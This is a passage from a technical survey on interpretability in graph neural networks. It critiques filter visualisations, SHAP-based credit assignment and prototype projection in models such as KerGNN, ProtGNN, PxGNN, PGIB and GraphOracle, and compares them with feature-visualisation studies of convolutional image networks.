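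The experiment is weaker evidence that the linear readout and the contrastive loss produce readable filters. Proszewska and Siddharth show only one pair of filters for each variant and do not measure how closely the filters resemble the motifs. They also gave the models two five-node filters for two five-node motifs, and nobody could match the number and size this way on a real dataset without knowing the motifs in advance. With two filters, the test cannot show what happens when a class has several typical structures or when there are more filters than structures to learn.

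If the nodes had no features, the loss function cannot have favoured the cycle's shape in the random walk variant. Both parts of the loss depend only on responses, and a five-node cycle gives the same responses as a triangle beside a separate edge of weight 2, because every node in either filter has edges with a total weight of 2 and so both filters have $5\cdot2^p$ walks of length $p$. The graphlet kernel would distinguish them because it would count the triangle.

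Proszewska and Siddharth also point out that, in the two classifiers with recognisable filters, each filter ended with a positive weight for its own class and a negative weight for the other. But they had set these signs before training. In their MUTAG experiments, the choice of starting weights had little effect on accuracy but did affect how readable the final weights were, so a tidy pattern in $W$ is partly a result of its starting values.

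The simpler readout may reduce accuracy somewhat. On four of five standard datasets, the random walk version was within about three percentage points of a one-layer KerGNN. On COLLAB, where the task is to identify a researcher's field from a collaboration network, it reached 62.8% accuracy, compared with 70.5% for KerGNN and 71.9% for RWNN. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the perceptron, since KerGNN also receives the raw node features.

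### Switching off one filter

To find out which filters matter to a trained GKNN, Cosmo and colleagues trained a model with 16 filters on MUTAG, set the pooled contribution of one filter at a time to zero, and measured how much the classification loss rose. They drew the four filters with the largest rise, each with the training molecule that contained its strongest response. This test is better evidence of a filter's importance than a picture or a response map, because it measures the filter's effect on the model's output, after the perceptron.

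The test can miss filters that duplicate each other. Suppose two filters always give the same response, $z_1=z_2$, and the perceptron computes their maximum as $z_1+\mathrm{ReLU}(z_2-z_1)$. Setting either response to zero changes nothing, so both filters look useless, but setting both to zero removes everything they contribute. The Jensen-Shannon term in GKNN's loss discourages such duplicates but doesn't rule them out.

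Setting filters to zero one at a time can also overrate them. If the score contains $10z_1-10z_2$ and the two responses are again equal, they cancel and have no effect on any prediction. Setting one of them to zero shifts the score by ten times the other response and could raise the loss sharply, so both filters would rank among the most important in the model. Testing pairs of filters would expose both errors, but a model with 16 filters would need 120 tests instead of 16.

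Setting a filter's response to zero to see how much the loss rises can be misleading, because zero is an unusual value for a response. Every MUTAG molecule contains carbon, and GKNN's usual kernel counts matching labels before the first round of colouring, so a filter with a carbon atom never has a total response of zero on this dataset. A filter with the same response to every molecule carries no information about the class, but setting that response to zero would still shift every score. Replacing the response with its average over the dataset would avoid this. With either method, a rise in loss shows that the model uses the filter's response, not that it needs the filter's shape, since a different filter with the same responses would produce the same scores.

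### Passing credit back to the nodes

SHAPExplainer, which Proszewska and Siddharth introduced in 2026, divides the credit for a single prediction among the filters and then among the nodes. It uses SHAP values, which come from game theory. An input's SHAP value is the average change in the model's output when that input is added, taken over every possible order of adding the inputs. Inputs not yet added keep typical values from a reference set. In practice, Proszewska and Siddharth use Deep SHAP, a faster approximation for neural networks.

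The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model and keep the table $S$, where $S_{ji}$ is the response of filter $i$ at node $j$. Pool it to get $z_i=\sum_j S_{ji}$, and take the logit $\hat p$ of the predicted class.
2. Calculate a SHAP value $\phi_i$ for each pooled response. These values and the average logit $\phi_0$ add up to $\hat p$.
3. Divide each filter's credit among the nodes in proportion to their responses, $w_j=\sum_i\phi_i S_{ji}/z_i$.
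4. Apply a softmax to the node scores and keep the nodes above a threshold as the explanation.

If the model pools by maximum, the node with the strongest response receives all of that filter's credit.

Consider a graph with three nodes and a linear readout with two filters. For the predicted class, filter 1 has weight 1 and filter 2 has weight −0.5. The pooled responses are 6 and 4, so the logit is $6-2=4$. Suppose the average pooled responses in the reference set are 3 and 10, which gives an average logit of $3-5=-2$. For a linear readout, the SHAP value is the weight multiplied by the difference from the average:

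$$\phi_1=1\cdot(6-3)=3,\qquad \phi_2=-0.5\cdot(4-10)=3.$$

These and the average logit add up to $-2+3+3=4$, as they should. The table compares the credit each node receives with what its responses add to the logit.

| Node | Response to filter 1 | Response to filter 2 | Added to the logit | SHAPExplainer's credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 0 | 4 | $3\cdot\frac46+3\cdot\frac04=2$ |
| b | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | $3\cdot\frac26+3\cdot\frac14=1.75$ |
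| c | 0 | 3 | −1.5 | $3\cdot\frac06+3\cdot\frac34=2.25$ |

Node c gets the most credit although its responses lower the logit. Filter 2 reasonably gets positive credit because it responded less than average, but the procedure then gives most of that credit to the node where filter 2 responded most. The shortfall in response has no location in the graph, yet dividing by $z_i$ assigns it one. After the softmax, the nodes have shares of 0.33, 0.25 and 0.42, so a threshold that keeps a single node would highlight c. This can happen whenever a filter with a negative weight responds less than average, but the example is constructed, and nobody seems to have measured how often it happens in trained models.

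The credit given to a node also depends on its whole neighbourhood, since $S_{ji}$ compares the filter with everything within one or more steps of node $j$. A carbon may be highlighted because of the nitro group next to it.

The size of the explanation depends on the threshold. Proszewska and Siddharth tried nine values. For datasets with known motifs, they chose the value whose highlighted nodes best overlapped the motifs. For the other datasets, they chose the value that did best on two tests of whether the highlighted nodes are sufficient and necessary for the prediction. A close match between highlighted nodes and a motif is therefore partly due to choosing the threshold to fit the motif.

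## Prototypes stored as vectors and displayed as subgraphs

A prototype is usually a vector (128 numbers long in ProtGNN), whereas a filter has edges. The model compares the prototype with a vector of the same length that a message-passing network computes from the input. The subgraph in a published picture comes from a later search for a graph whose vector resembles the prototype. The picture's accuracy depends on that search, and the picture can go out of date if the prototype changes afterwards.

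### How ProtGNN scores a molecule

The design comes from image classification, where networks project each prototype vector onto the nearest patch of a training image, as *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026) describes. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *ProtGNN*, applied it to graphs. Their encoder $f$ can be any standard message-passing network. It turns the whole input graph into one vector $h$ by taking the sum or the maximum of the final node vectors. Each class has five prototypes, which start as random vectors, and the model scores the similarity between $h$ and each prototype $p$:

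$$\mathrm{sim}(p,h)=\log\frac{\lVert p-h\rVert^2+1}{\lVert p-h\rVert^2+\epsilon},\qquad \epsilon=0.0001.$$

Identical vectors score 9.2, vectors 0.1 apart score 4.6, and vectors 1 apart score 0.7. A linear layer and a softmax convert the scores into class probabilities. The linear layer's weights start at 1 between a prototype and its own class and at 0 elsewhere, so at first a class's logit is the sum of the similarity scores of its five prototypes.

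Three terms join the classification loss. For a training graph $x_i$ of class $y_i$, with $P_k$ the prototypes of class $k$, they are

$$\mathrm{Clst}=\frac1n\sum_i\min_{p\in P_{y_i}}\lVert f(x_i)-p\rVert^2,\qquad \mathrm{Sep}=-\frac1n\sum_i\min_{p\notin P_{y_i}}\lVert f(x_i)-p\rVert^2,$$

$$\mathrm{Div}=\sum_k\sum_{\substack{p\ne p'\\ p,p'\in P_k}}\max\bigl(0,\cos(p,p')-0.3\bigr).$$

The first term, with weight 0.10, pulls each graph's vector towards a prototype of its own class. The separation term, with weight 0.05, pushes it away from the prototypes of other classes. The diversity term, with weight 0.01, keeps the prototypes of one class apart. Without the diversity term, some prototypes became nearly identical on BBBP, a set of molecules labelled by whether they cross the blood–brain barrier. All these terms act on vectors of whole graphs, and none rewards a prototype for resembling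 part of a graph.

### The search for a subgraph

To make a prototype visible, Zhang and colleagues replace its vector with that of the nearest subgraph in a training graph of the same class, a step they call projection. Immediately afterwards, the prototype and the displayed subgraph have the same vector.

A molecule has far too many connected subgraphs to test them all, so the projection uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs:

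1. Start from a complete training graph.
2. Remove one node at a time from its periphery, choosing among nodes with few neighbours so that the rest stays connected.
3. At each removal, favour choices that have led to high similarity before, with a bonus for choices that the search has rarely tried.
4. Stop at about five nodes and credit every removal on the path with the similarity of the subgraph that remains.
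5. After 20 rounds, keep the small subgraph with the highest similarity found.

The search is approximate, and its rule for removing nodes may bias the result. In the graph of a nitro compound drawn without hydrogens, each nitro oxygen has a single neighbour, so the oxygens are among the first candidates for removal. The search can still keep them if the similarity score is high.

The restriction to one class matters more. The search can display a nitro group as a prototype of the mutagens in MUTAG, even though the non-mutagens are also nitro compounds and the same group taken from them has the same vector. A reader could not tell from the picture that both classes contain the group.

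### ProtGNN+ and its highlighted subgraphs

ProtGNN shows prototypes but does not mark anything in the input. A variant, ProtGNN+, selects the part of the input that is most similar to each prototype and uses that part's vector to calculate the score. A small neural network gives each edge a weight between 0 and 1, based on the vectors of its two nodes and the prototype. The network learns to maximise

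$$\mathrm{sim}(p_k,f(G_s))-0.01\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_{i,j}e_{ij}-10\Bigr),$$

where $G_s$ is the input with edge weights $e_{ij}$. The size limit is soft. Exceeding it by ten costs only 0.1, while similarity can reach 9.2.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the selection preserves a correct classification if each selected part has a vector close to that of the whole graph and the correct class has a much higher logit than the next class. The required gap is $2m\log((1+\delta)(2-\delta))$, where $m$ is the number of prototypes per class and $\delta$, between 0 and 1, controls the closeness condition. With five prototypes per class, the gap is between 6.9 and 8.1, so the guarantee covers only predictions where ProtGNN already gives the correct class at least about a thousand times the probability of the next one.

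### What the ProtGNN experiments found

On MUTAG, averaged over three random splits, ProtGNN reached 76.7% accuracy with a graph convolutional encoder and 90.7% with GIN. The same networks without prototypes reached 73.3% and 93.3%, and ProtGNN+ reached 73.3% and 91.7%. These differences mean little because each test set held about 19 molecules, so one molecule changes the accuracy on a split by about five percentage points. Accuracy rose with the number of prototypes per class up to about five and then levelled off. Training on BBBP took 178 seconds for the plain network, 506 for ProtGNN and 633 for ProtGNN+. Replacing ProtGNN+'s selection network with tree search increased the training time to more than two hours.

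The evidence for interpretability consists of case studies. The MUTAG prototypes for mutagens contained nitro groups and carbon rings. On a dataset of sentences stored as graphs of words, ProtGNN+ classified "can take the grandkids or the grandparents and never worry about anyone being bored" as positive and highlighted "never worry about bored". One of the positive prototypes was "kind of entertainment love to have". These examples are easy to follow, but Zhang and colleagues also call such explanations "always faithful to the classification decisions". This is true of the vectors, which produce the scores, but it is true of the displayed subgraphs only as far as each one still matches its vector.

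### PxGNN: decoding vectors into graphs

Dai (2022), in *Towards Prototype-Based Self-Explainable Graph Neural Network*, objected that ProtGNN's search is slow and that subgraphs of the training data may not be representative. The alternative, PxGNN, stores a prototype as one vector per node and decodes these vectors into a graph. A small network turns each node vector $\tilde h_i$ into node features $\tilde x_i$, and every pair of nodes gets an edge weight

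$$\tilde S_{ij}=\sigma\bigl(W\cdot[\tilde x_i;\tilde x_j]\bigr),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and the brackets join the two feature vectors. The encoder then turns the decoded graph back into a single vector and compares it with the vector of the input. Because the decoded graph is part of the calculation, the picture changes whenever the prototype does.

The classification loss alone would not make such a graph look like a molecule, so PxGNN also trains the decoder to reconstruct the node features and edges of real graphs from their encoded node vectors. For each class, it clusters the vectors of the training graphs, starts each prototype from the graph nearest to a cluster's centre, and penalises movement away from that starting point. On the two datasets where Dai tested the parts separately, accuracy and prototype quality both fell without the reconstruction loss or the penalty.

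The starting graph also directly affects the picture. The decoder keeps an edge from the starting graph if its weight exceeds 0.2, but adds a new edge only if its weight exceeds 0.8. A derivation from the published formula shows why this matters for rings. Before the sigmoid, an edge's score is one number for its first node plus one for its second. If the atoms of a six-membered ring are numbered 1 to 6, the scores for pairs 1–2 and 4–5 have the same sum as those for 1–5 and 4–2. A single threshold therefore cannot produce the ring, because the first two pairs are bonds and must score above it, while the other two are not bonds and must score at or below it. The same argument applies to any two bonds of the ring that share no atom, so at least four of the six must come from the starting molecule. The PxGNN prototype for MUTAG shows a carbon ring with a nitro group, and that ring is largely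 a copy of a ring in one training molecule.

Dai judged prototype quality in three ways. A separately trained network classified each prototype graph, and its average confidence in the intended class on MUTAG was 94.5% for PxGNN and 55.9% for ProtGNN. The silhouette score, which is higher when prototypes divide the data into tight, well-separated clusters, was 0.745 for PxGNN and 0.629 for ProtGNN. To compare learned prototypes with known ones, Dai took five sentence graphs per class and made 20 altered copies of each. PxGNN's prototypes were an average distance of 2.23 from the originals, compared with 2.88 and 2.94 for two methods that explain an already trained network.

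The confidence scores partly reflect size, because they come from a network trained on whole molecules. PxGNN's prototypes start as whole molecules, whereas ProtGNN's are small fragments unlike anything in the training data. The distances are computed in another trained network's embedding space, so they do not directly measure structural similarity. Dai also tuned PxGNN's settings partly on prototype quality. None of the three tests shows how much the classifier depends on a prototype's structure.

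### PGIB: comparing only part of the input

Seo, Kim and Park (2023), in *Interpretable Prototype-based Graph Information Bottleneck*, attributed ProtGNN's uninformative prototypes to its use of one vector for the whole graph. In their example, a mutagenic molecule, ProtGNN's prototype covered many rings and left out the nitro group. The omission is weak evidence of a fault if the nitro group occurs in both classes, but a vector for a whole molecule does mix information from all its parts.

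PGIB applies an information bottleneck, a training objective that keeps what predicts the label and discards as much else as possible. For each node, a small network computes the probability of keeping the node's vector, and the model replaces the vectors it drops with noise. It then pools the vectors and compares the result with seven prototypes per class, using ProtGNN's similarity function. A further loss term ties the prototypes to the selected parts, and the pictures depend on the weight that the designers give this term. The prototypes on the mutagenicity data lacked the nitro group when the weight was too low, and the prototypes lost their variety when it was too high.

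PGIB also merges prototypes that give nearly the same scores to all the selected training subgraphs. Starting at epoch 100, it merges the most similar 30% of pairs every 50 epochs and adds up their weights. This is a sensible test for duplicates because it compares how the prototypes score subgraphs. However, it can merge two prototypes that are displayed as different subgraphs, and then one of those subgraphs is no longer shown.

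PGIB projects prototypes as ProtGNN does, but in PGIB this introduces a mismatch. PGIB computes the node vectors on the complete input and removes nodes afterwards, so a kept nitrogen still carries information about the carbon next to it. During projection, the encoder receives only the training subgraph. For example, the nitrogen's sum after one step is $(1,1,2)$ in nitromethane but $(0,1,2)$ in an isolated nitro group. The same group can thus have one vector as part of an input and another as a displayed subgraph.

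PGIB's final layer receives both the selected subgraph's vector and the similarity scores, so the model can classify without its prototypes. In *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025) found that masking the prototypes changed PGIB's predictions little on most datasets, and they attributed its dependence on the individual input to this design. It is also uncertain whether PGIB is more accurate than ProtGNN. On MUTAG, Seo and colleagues report 85.0% for PGIB and 80.5% for ProtGNN, but Liu and colleagues measured 75.0% and 78.0%.

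### Models without a projection

Wang and Zheng (2024), in *Unveiling Global Interactive Patterns across Graphs*, argue that projection can bias an explanation. Their model, GIP, avoids projection by learning prototypes that are themselves graphs. It groups the input's nodes into clusters and compares the smaller graph of clusters with each prototype, using the same random walk kernel as RWNN. GIP is in effect a filter model and, like RWNN, has equivalent filters. Each node in its pictures represents a cluster, which may contain dozens of atoms. *Subgraph Concept Networks* (2026) drew GIP's prototypes for a dataset with planted grids, and no grid was recognisable, though unsuitable settings may have been the cause. The paper labelled the nodes in those drawings by majority vote over the matching parts of real graphs, which reintroduces an approximate step between the prototype and its picture.

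GraphOracle, the model that Liu and colleagues introduced, uses real subgraphs as its reference points. Before training, it collects them with random walks that start from the nodes with the most neighbours. During training, the same GIN encoder computes a vector for each input graph $G$ and each subgraph $S_j$, and their similarity is

$$\psi(G,S_j)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z_G-z_{S_j}\rVert^2}{2\theta^2}\right),$$

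where $\theta$ is fixed at 1. Fully connected layers turn these similarities into a class. An extra loss term rewards the model for assigning each subgraph clearly to one class. On MUTAG, GraphOracle reached 91.0% accuracy, the best of the seven models tested, but on the larger Mutagenicity set it reached 76.1%, below ProtGNN's 80.4%.

To explain a class, Liu and colleagues rank the subgraphs by the weights in the last layer. This ranking is exact only when there is a single layer, and they generally use two. The last layer then takes hidden units as inputs, and each hidden unit can mix the similarities to every subgraph, so column $j$ of the last layer's weight matrix need not correspond to subgraph $j$.

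The top-ranked subgraph for mutagens contained a nitro group, and on BA-2motifs the cycle and the house appeared among the top four for their classes. ProtGNN's top four for the house class included a house with irrelevant nodes attached, and PGIB's included a cycle but no house. PGIB's prototypes are a poor basis for comparison because its model classified BA-2motifs with only 54% accuracy, barely better than guessing, so they could hardly show how a successful classifier works.

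### Two subgraphs with one vector

Projection returns a single subgraph even when many would fit equally well. For example, the carbon skeleton of naphthalene, in which two six-membered rings share a bond, has ten atoms and eleven bonds, as does a skeleton of two five-membered rings joined by a bond. In both, two atoms have three neighbours, four others are each next to one of those two, and the remaining four are next to neither. Further rounds of 1-WL never separate the skeletons, so every standard message-passing encoder gives them the same vector. Both are connected, so ProtGNN's search could display either. Since the 1991 study linked mutagenicity to fused rings, a chemist might take a picture of two fused rings as confirmation, even though the unfused pair has the same vector. Atom labels or bond types can remove some of these ties.

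None of these models resolves the ambiguity. PxGNN passes its decoded graph through a message-passing encoder, GraphOracle uses GIN, and GIP's walk kernel gives both skeletons the same response.

*Global Concept Explanations for Graphs by Contrastive Learning* (2024) uses an explicit rule to choose among candidates. It represents a learned concept by the smallest graph whose vector is similar enough to the concept's, and finds that graph with a genetic algorithm. The result is easier to interpret because readers know why that graph was chosen, but it depends on the similarity threshold. *k-Nearest Neighbors in Gromov–Wasserstein Space* (2026) avoids embeddings and classifies a graph by its nearest training graphs, using a distance that is zero only for isomorphic graphs, which a distance between learned vectors cannot guarantee.

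### Close vectors and unlike structures

A small distance can also mislead when the two vectors differ. A simple encoder that only adds up one-hot atom features, ordered as carbon, nitrogen and oxygen, maps nitrobenzene to $(6,1,2)$, phenol to $(6,0,1)$ and an isolated nitro group to $(0,1,2)$. Nitrobenzene is then 1.4 away from phenol, which contains no nitrogen, but 6 away from the nitro group that it contains. With ProtGNN's similarity function, nitrobenzene would score 0.41 against a phenol prototype and 0.03 against a nitro prototype. A trained encoder can weight the features differently, but training pushes it to separate the classes, so two unlike molecules of the same class may well end up close together.

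This toy case also suggests why ProtGNN's prototypes might fill up with rings. The training loss places them near the vectors of whole molecules, and when the encoder sums over nodes, a subgraph with many ring atoms is closer to those vectors than a nitro group is. ProtGNN+ and PGIB reduce the problem by comparing prototypes with parts of the input. GraphOracle still compares whole graphs with small subgraphs, so a high similarity does not mean that the graph contains the subgraph.

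### Prototypes that move after projection

After each projection, ProtGNN's prototypes match their displayed subgraphs only until the next training step, which changes both the prototypes and the encoder. Zhang and colleagues project every 50 epochs after epoch 100, so by their published algorithm the first projection comes at epoch 150. Training runs for up to 500 epochs and stops early based on validation accuracy. If the saved model comes from epoch 190, its prototypes have had 40 epochs to change since the last projection. A model saved before epoch 150 would have prototypes that never matched any subgraph. When Liu and colleagues trained ProtGNN, they started projecting at epoch 50 to ensure at least one projection on every dataset.

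Zhang and colleagues do not report how far the prototypes move between projections. Even a small shift could matter, since a distance of 0.1 halves the similarity between a prototype and the subgraph displayed for it. Projecting again after training would restore the match but would also change the scores the final layer was trained on.

PIGNN, a model in the thesis *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024), deals with both problems by splitting every epoch into three phases. It trains the encoder and prototypes, projects each prototype onto the closest training subgraph, and then trains the final layer on the projected prototypes.

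| Model | What the picture shows | When it matches the prototype in use |
|---|---|---|
| ProtGNN, PGIB | Nearest training subgraph found by tree search | Immediately after a projection |
| PIGNN | Nearest training subgraph | At the end of every epoch |
| PxGNN | Graph decoded from node vectors | Always, except that a drawing may hide the edge weights |
| GIP | Learned graph of clusters | Always, for the edges and features it includes |
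| GraphOracle | Subgraph collected before training | Always, because the encoder recomputes its vector |

*MotifGPL* (2024), a model of social segregation in cities, represents a node's surroundings as random-walk sequences, which a recurrent neural network encodes as a vector to compare with the prototypes. The projected subgraph therefore depends on this second encoder as well as on the prototype.

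Extracting prototypes from a trained model avoids the timing problem because the weights no longer change. *DGPExplainer* (2026) extracts sequences of prototypes this way from networks that process graphs changing over time. The classifier never used those prototypes to make its predictions, so their connection to its decisions needs separate evidence.

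## Comparison with filter visualisation in convolutional networks

Researchers visualised the filters of image networks years before those of graph networks, and Feng and colleagues present KerGNN's visualisations as a continuation of that practice. The image filter visualisations have been tested much more, partly through experiments that asked hundreds of people to make predictions from them. Whether those results apply to graphs depends on how similar the two kinds of filter are.

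### Three kinds of picture

A convolutional network passes an image through a series of layers. Each filter in the first layer is a small grid of weights, with one weight per pixel for each of the three colours. The network slides the grid across the image, and at every position it multiplies each weight by the pixel value underneath and adds up the products. These sums form a map of responses, and the filters of the second layer slide over the maps from the first.

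A first-layer filter has one weight for each pixel and colour, so its weights can be displayed as a small colour image. Many of these images look like edges at some angle or blobs of colour. Zeiler and Fergus used such images to improve a network in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). The network's 11-by-11 filters mostly picked up very fine or very coarse patterns, and accuracy rose when they tried 7-by-7 filters with a smaller step between positions. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel left the very first layers out of a large experiment because people can read those filters directly.

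A second-layer filter may have a weight for each of 64 response maps at every position, so it cannot be shown directly as a colour image. An alternative is to search a collection of images for the patches that produce the strongest response. Zeiler and Fergus showed the nine strongest patches for a filter, next to a reconstruction of the pixels that had contributed most. The method works at any depth, but a real patch always contains more than the feature of interest. If all nine patches show dogs' faces, the filter might respond to the whole face or only to the eyes.

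The other approach is to generate an image that excites the filter. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, start from random noise and repeatedly adjust the pixels to raise the response. They argue that this separates what causes a response from what merely accompanies the cause. Without constraints, however, the method produces noisy high-frequency patterns that excite the filter strongly but never occur in photographs. To avoid these patterns, they shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly between steps, or penalise differences between neighbouring pixels. Other researchers restrict the search to images that a generative model could produce. These images look the most realistic, but it becomes unclear which parts come from the network being studied and which from the generative model.

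A single optimised image can also mislead because it may omit other inputs that the unit responds to. One image by Olah and colleagues seemed to show the tops of dogs' heads, with eyes. When they generated several images for the same unit and forced them to differ, some had no eyes, but all shared a fur texture. Photographs that activated the unit supported this reading, including one of a spoon with a similar colour and texture. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars, which no single image would have shown.

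### Convolution as a kernel score

KerGNN's drawings correspond to the printed weights of a first-layer image filter. To justify the comparison, Feng and colleagues write convolution as a kernel. If $x$ is an image patch as a list of pixel values and $z$ is the filter, an ordinary layer computes $\sigma(z^\top x)$, leaving out the constant term. They replace the nonlinear function with an exponential, which gives

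$$K(x,z)=\exp(z^\top x),$$

and this is a kernel. KerGNN's response $K(G_v,H_i)$ then has the same form, with the neighbourhood $G_v$ in place of the patch and the graph filter $H_i$ in place of the weights.

Feng and colleagues say that the equivalence is approximate and holds "under suitable assumptions". They treat the layer's output as a projection of the patch onto the filters in the kernel's infinite-dimensional feature space. They assume that a finite set of filters approximates that space well enough, and that the exponential is similar to the usual nonlinear functions. They do not mention that the responses are the coordinates of a projection only if the filters are orthogonal in the feature space. With this kernel the filters are never orthogonal, because $\exp(z_i^\top z_j)$ is always positive. This probably matters little in practice, since the next layer can correct for the overlap.

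But even an exact equivalence would not make the two kinds of drawing equally informative, because that depends on how much of the filter can be recovered from its kernel scores. With the exponential kernel, the whole filter can be recovered, since the logarithm of each score is the dot product $z^\top x$. For a 3-by-3 filter on grey images, nine patches with one bright pixel each would be enough to find the nine weights. Two different filters must therefore give different scores on at least one patch. The scores of a walk kernel depend only on the filter's walk tables, so a hexagon and a pair of triangles can give the same score on every input.

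Image networks also have some freedom of this kind. With ReLU as the nonlinear function, doubling a filter's weights and constant term and halving the next layer's weights on its responses leaves the output unchanged. The printed filter then has more contrast, but an edge filter still shows an edge at the same angle.

### Pixels have places and neighbours do not

The top-left weight of an image filter always multiplies the top-left pixel of a patch. A graph node's neighbours have no such fixed positions, so a graph filter must give the same response whatever order they come in. This severely restricts a dot product. If a 3-by-3 image filter had to ignore the order of its nine pixels, all nine weights would have to be equal, and the filter could measure only the average brightness of the patch.

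Feng and colleagues show this restriction in ordinary message passing by describing the graph convolutional network as a special case of KerGNN in which each filter is a single node with a feature vector and no edges. (Their derivation moves a sum inside the nonlinear function, which is exact only if that function is linear.) For a molecule, such a filter in the first layer has one weight for carbon, one for nitrogen and so on. It is the closest counterpart to a first-layer image filter, and its weights can be worked out from its responses before the nonlinear function, but a drawing of it would show only one node.

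A filter can detect edges among the neighbours only if its response is more than a weighted sum of node features. The walk kernel does this by multiplying the features at the two ends of each walk, so its response is quadratic in the input. The table shows what this implies for a first-layer filter, based on the published formulas.

| | Image filter, before the nonlinear function | Graph filter with the walk kernel of RWNN or KerGNN |
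|---|---|---|
| Doubling every input value | Doubles the response | Quadruples the response |
| Reversing the sign of every input value | Reverses the sign of the response | Changes nothing |
| Two filters with the same responses | Have the same weights | May have different shapes |
| Strongest input of a given size | Proportional to the filter | May look quite different from the filter |

Among image patches with the same total contrast (the sum of squared pixel values), the one that activates a linear filter most has the same pattern as the filter's weights. In the first layer, displaying the weights as an image and optimising a patch to maximise the filter's response therefore give the same picture, which is a reason to trust both methods.

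A nitro-shaped filter, O–N–O, has no such agreement. For walks of length 1, its response is four times the number of nitrogen–oxygen bonds in the input, so a nitro group scores 8. Among graphs with six nodes, the maximum score is 36, for three nitrogens each bonded to the same three oxygens. Optimising the input would therefore not return a nitro group.

Filters in deeper layers cannot be visualised directly in either kind of network, but a second-layer KerGNN filter still has a readable set of edges, unlike a second-layer image filter.

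### Can people predict responses from the pictures?

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) measured how informative optimised images are by asking people to predict a unit's response. Participants saw images of what excites a unit of the image network Inception V1 most and least, then chose which of two new photographs would excite it more. They were right 82% of the time with optimised images, compared with 50% for guessing. With the photographs that excite the unit most, they were right 92% of the time and answered faster and with more confidence.

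The experiment had only ten participants, but a second one with 23 gave the same ordering. Experts did no better than lay people. Participants did only slightly better on units whose pictures looked especially clear than on random units, and the difference was not statistically significant. So the optimised images carry information, but images found by searching a dataset carry more. The task was about as easy as it could be, because the two photographs came from opposite extremes of the unit's responses.

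*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested the claim that optimised images isolate causes. In an online experiment, 323 participants compared two copies of a photograph, each with a square covered in a different place, and chose the one that would excite the unit more. Their accuracy was about 67% with optimised images, 66% to 67% with photographs or other kinds of picture, and 60% without any pictures. Optimised images therefore gave no advantage over other pictures, even though the task should have suited them best.

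Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel ran a much larger experiment, in which more than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units in nine networks. For every network, people answered more accurately with photographs than with optimised images. Accuracy with optimised images fell almost to chance when the researchers made the choice slightly harder for two of the networks, by replacing the most extreme query photographs with ones at the 99th percentile of responses. People had apparently learned what excites a unit most, but little about its ordinary behaviour.

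Even these modest scores may overstate how interpretable the units are. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated the task but replaced the most exciting photographs with ones from the middle of the ranking, which should reveal almost nothing about the unit. People still scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, because the least exciting photographs were still shown and participants could use them to rule out an answer without knowing what the unit responds to. Subtracting these baselines reverses a published ranking of the two networks. ResNet-50 had looked more interpretable, at 83% against 80%, but it is 23 points above its baseline, while ViT-B/32 is about 26 points above its own.

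In their own study of six networks, Colin and colleagues showed people one new photograph, instead of asking them to choose between two, and had them click where they expected a feature to respond. Features of DINOv2, a widely used network, had the lowest median score, 71 on a scale where 50 is chance, compared with 86 for the best network. In a separate task, people described features in words and rated their confidence. They were most confident about DINOv2, which suggests that confidence is a poor guide to whether someone has understood a feature.

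### Do networks process the pictures like photographs?

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested optimised images without human participants. For each output class of Inception V1, they compared the activity that the optimised image caused in every layer with the activity caused by real photographs. The upper reference point was the similarity between photographs of the same class, and the lower one was the similarity between photographs of different classes. In the first two thirds of the layers, the activity caused by an optimised image was no closer to that of photographs of its class than the activity caused by photographs of other classes was. The similarity rose only in the last third. Some difference in the early layers is harmless, since a useful image need not have the colours of a photograph, but Geirhos and colleagues reasonably expected more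 agreement in the middle layers, which respond to parts of objects.

Researchers have modified trained networks so that the optimised images for a whole layer are unrelated to what its units respond to in photographs. Accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point in one case and did not change in another. This is possible because optimised images are so unlike photographs that a network can process the two differently.

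Their theoretical argument is more general. The following example, constructed here, illustrates their theorem. Suppose a unit has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 and 1, and computes either $0.9x_1+0.1x_2$ or $0.1x_1+0.9x_2$. Both versions reach their maximum of 1 when both inputs are 1, and their minimum of 0 when both are 0. But for $x_1=1$ and $x_2=0$, one version gives 0.9 and the other 0.1. Even for a function this simple, knowing the most and least exciting inputs is not enough to predict the output for other inputs, whereas knowing the two weights would be.

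Newer methods try to make the pictures more like photographs. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts an image until the activity it causes in several layers has the same distribution as the activity from real reference photographs, rather than maximising a response. CLIP, a separate network that matches images with text, recognised the intended class in 66.6% of the images made for ResNet50, compared with 12.9% for an earlier method called MACO and 69.1% for real photographs. In a study, 58 people also rated the new images higher and described them more accurately.

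These are large gains in recognisability, though some of the improvement must come from the reference photographs. Görgün and colleagues try to limit this by giving more weight to activity that contributes to the unit in question, which removes some irrelevant background. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) raises the related worry that hand-designed constraints on optimised images may introduce biases from outside the network, and proposes another method, EnergyDPS, to avoid them.

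### ProtoPNet and the bird's stomach

Designs like ProtGNN are based on ProtoPNet, an image model that Chen, Li and colleagues introduced in 2019. A convolutional network turns an image into a grid of vectors, one for each region. ProtoPNet compares every region with every prototype, keeps the highest similarity for each prototype and uses these scores to choose the class. It waits until the end of training to project each prototype onto the nearest region of a training image. After that, it adjusts only the final layer, so its prototypes, unlike ProtGNN's, cannot move away from the regions they were projected onto.

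Using models that identify 200 species of birds, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) showed in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that a matching vector is still not enough. An explanation of the form "this looks like that" works only if the model rates two regions as similar exactly when a person does. They tested both directions of this condition.

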